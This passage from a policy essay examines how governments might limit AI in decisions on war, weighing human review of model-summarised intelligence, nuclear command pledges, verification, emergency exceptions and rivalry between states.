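| Erskine's responsibilities of restraint | Ministers could have a duty to ask whether AI contributed | If the official giving the briefing does not know |

Most of the limits fail for lack of information. Zala's limit, for example, would have prevented the strike if the summary had kept its label through the estimate and the briefing. Davis's ban would fail even with perfect labelling, because it applies only to the last step.

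A government could instead ban AI from everything that contributes to a decision on war. That would have prevented this omission, but analysts would lose machine search and translation when they had the most to read. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because nobody knows in advance which material will matter. For example, a model might summarise the reports for a routine survey that becomes evidence for war two months later.

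Johnson, a scholar of military technology, reaches a similar conclusion about the battlefield. He expects limits on automating tactical decisions to do little to contain the strategic effects. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, recommends spreading human influence throughout the forming, evaluating and carrying out of a decision instead of concentrating it at one point. This is right in principle, but an agency cannot check everything equally thoroughly.

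Starting from the decision and working backwards would be more practical. Before ministers approve a strike, the agency would list the factual claims on which the decision depends. Analysts who had not worked on the estimate would then read the original reports behind any claim that had passed through a model. With a log, they could find the 40 reports in minutes. At five minutes each, reading them would take 200 minutes, or 50 if four analysts shared the work. They would find the six reports about the returning brigade before the cabinet's meeting ended. They would not find any report the search software had missed, so one of them should also run a separate search.

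The check would have to cover every agency that advised the cabinet. Erskine and Miller expect different agencies, and even groups within one agency, to build their own AI systems, so a leader may receive several competing assessments in a crisis.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. The main commitments differ in which part of a decision they cover.

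| Commitment | What people must control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| France, Britain and the United States, 2022, at a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear decision-making in general | Political pledge |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024, supported by 61 states | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Not binding |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement by the two leaders |
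| American nuclear planning guidance, 2024 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions | Policy that a president can change |
| American defence authorisation act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions | Statement of policy in a statute |

For intelligence agencies, the important word is "informing". A president who personally ordered a nuclear strike after reading only a model's assessment would still comply with the Biden–Xi statement. The Blueprint and the American guidance appear to require a person's involvement earlier, in preparing the information. But they leave room for argument over which actions are "critical", and an agency could say that summarising 40 reports is not.

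By late 2026, American written commitments were weaker than they had been two years earlier. The 2024 framework on AI in national security required agencies to keep people involved in actions critical to informing nuclear decisions, but that rule almost certainly lapsed when NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25. The statute is more durable than the framework but covers less of the process. The statement by Biden and Xi provided for no inspections or complaints procedure, so either government could abandon it without formally withdrawing.

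The United Nations has moved slowly on military AI. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked states, companies and researchers for their views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, and the Secretary-General published a report on the replies in June 2025. Later that year the Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against it. The American vote shows how hard it would be to turn the country's own pledges into a shared obligation, although it did not withdraw them.

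The pledges may also forbid something no government wants to do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let machines launch nuclear weapons, and that the danger comes from arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines. Erskine and Miller likewise find very little interest anywhere in automating the decision. If so, the pledges are easy to keep but leave most of the risk in place, since a bad summary can lead a leader to miscalculate even when every human control is working.

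Hardly any international commitments outside the nuclear field cover AI in decisions to go to war. Erskine and Miller call this a regulatory blind spot. Diplomats have concentrated on autonomous weapons, and software that summarises reports does not look dangerous. Governments also deliberate about war in secret and dislike outside limits on how they do it. The Blueprint does, however, mention the risk that AI will lower the threshold for conflict.

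### Verification, emergencies and rivals

No outsider can reliably verify that a person controls a decision. Satellite images can reveal how many missile silos a country has, but not whether an officer weighs the evidence before approving a launch. A government could also replace its software the day after an inspection.

Zala therefore proposes informal measures, such as regular talks, exchanges of information and unilateral moratoriums. Luba Zatsepina of Liverpool John Moores University adds joint research on AI safety among nuclear states. Rivals could use these measures to tell each other how they handle a suspected false alarm, but the measures would not prove compliance. A country's own inspectors can learn much more, because they can read the logs and watch officials use the system in exercises.

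Any limit also needs an exception for attacks that arrive within minutes. Warships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and waiting for a minister's approval would make them useless. The exception should allow software to intercept a weapon or move forces out of the way, but not to strike the country that seems to have launched it. Deeks's example of colliding drones shows that this boundary can fail, because each side can treat the other's defence as an attack. The government should therefore list the permitted actions before a crisis and test how they interact with other countries' systems. Deeks also wants governments to be open about their reviews of AI errors, and suggests investigations of civilian casualties as a model.

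Rivals may not accept any limits. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* describes Washington and Beijing as each worrying that restraint would give the other a strategic advantage. How much a state would lose by acting alone depends on the limit. If it gave up AI in warning and analysis altogether, it might detect an attack later than a rival would, and it could not verify that the rival had done the same. It would lose much less by leaving nuclear launch decisions to humans, if its forces can survive a first strike.

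Reading the original reports before a strike is worth doing whatever rivals do, because it protects the state from its own mistakes. It takes 50 minutes, and that delay could matter if Norland really is about to attack. In the meantime, the government could respond to the unchecked warning with reversible steps, such as moving aircraft to safer bases. It would have to choose those steps carefully and perhaps explain them to Norland, whose analysts may also be using a model to interpret the aircraft movements.
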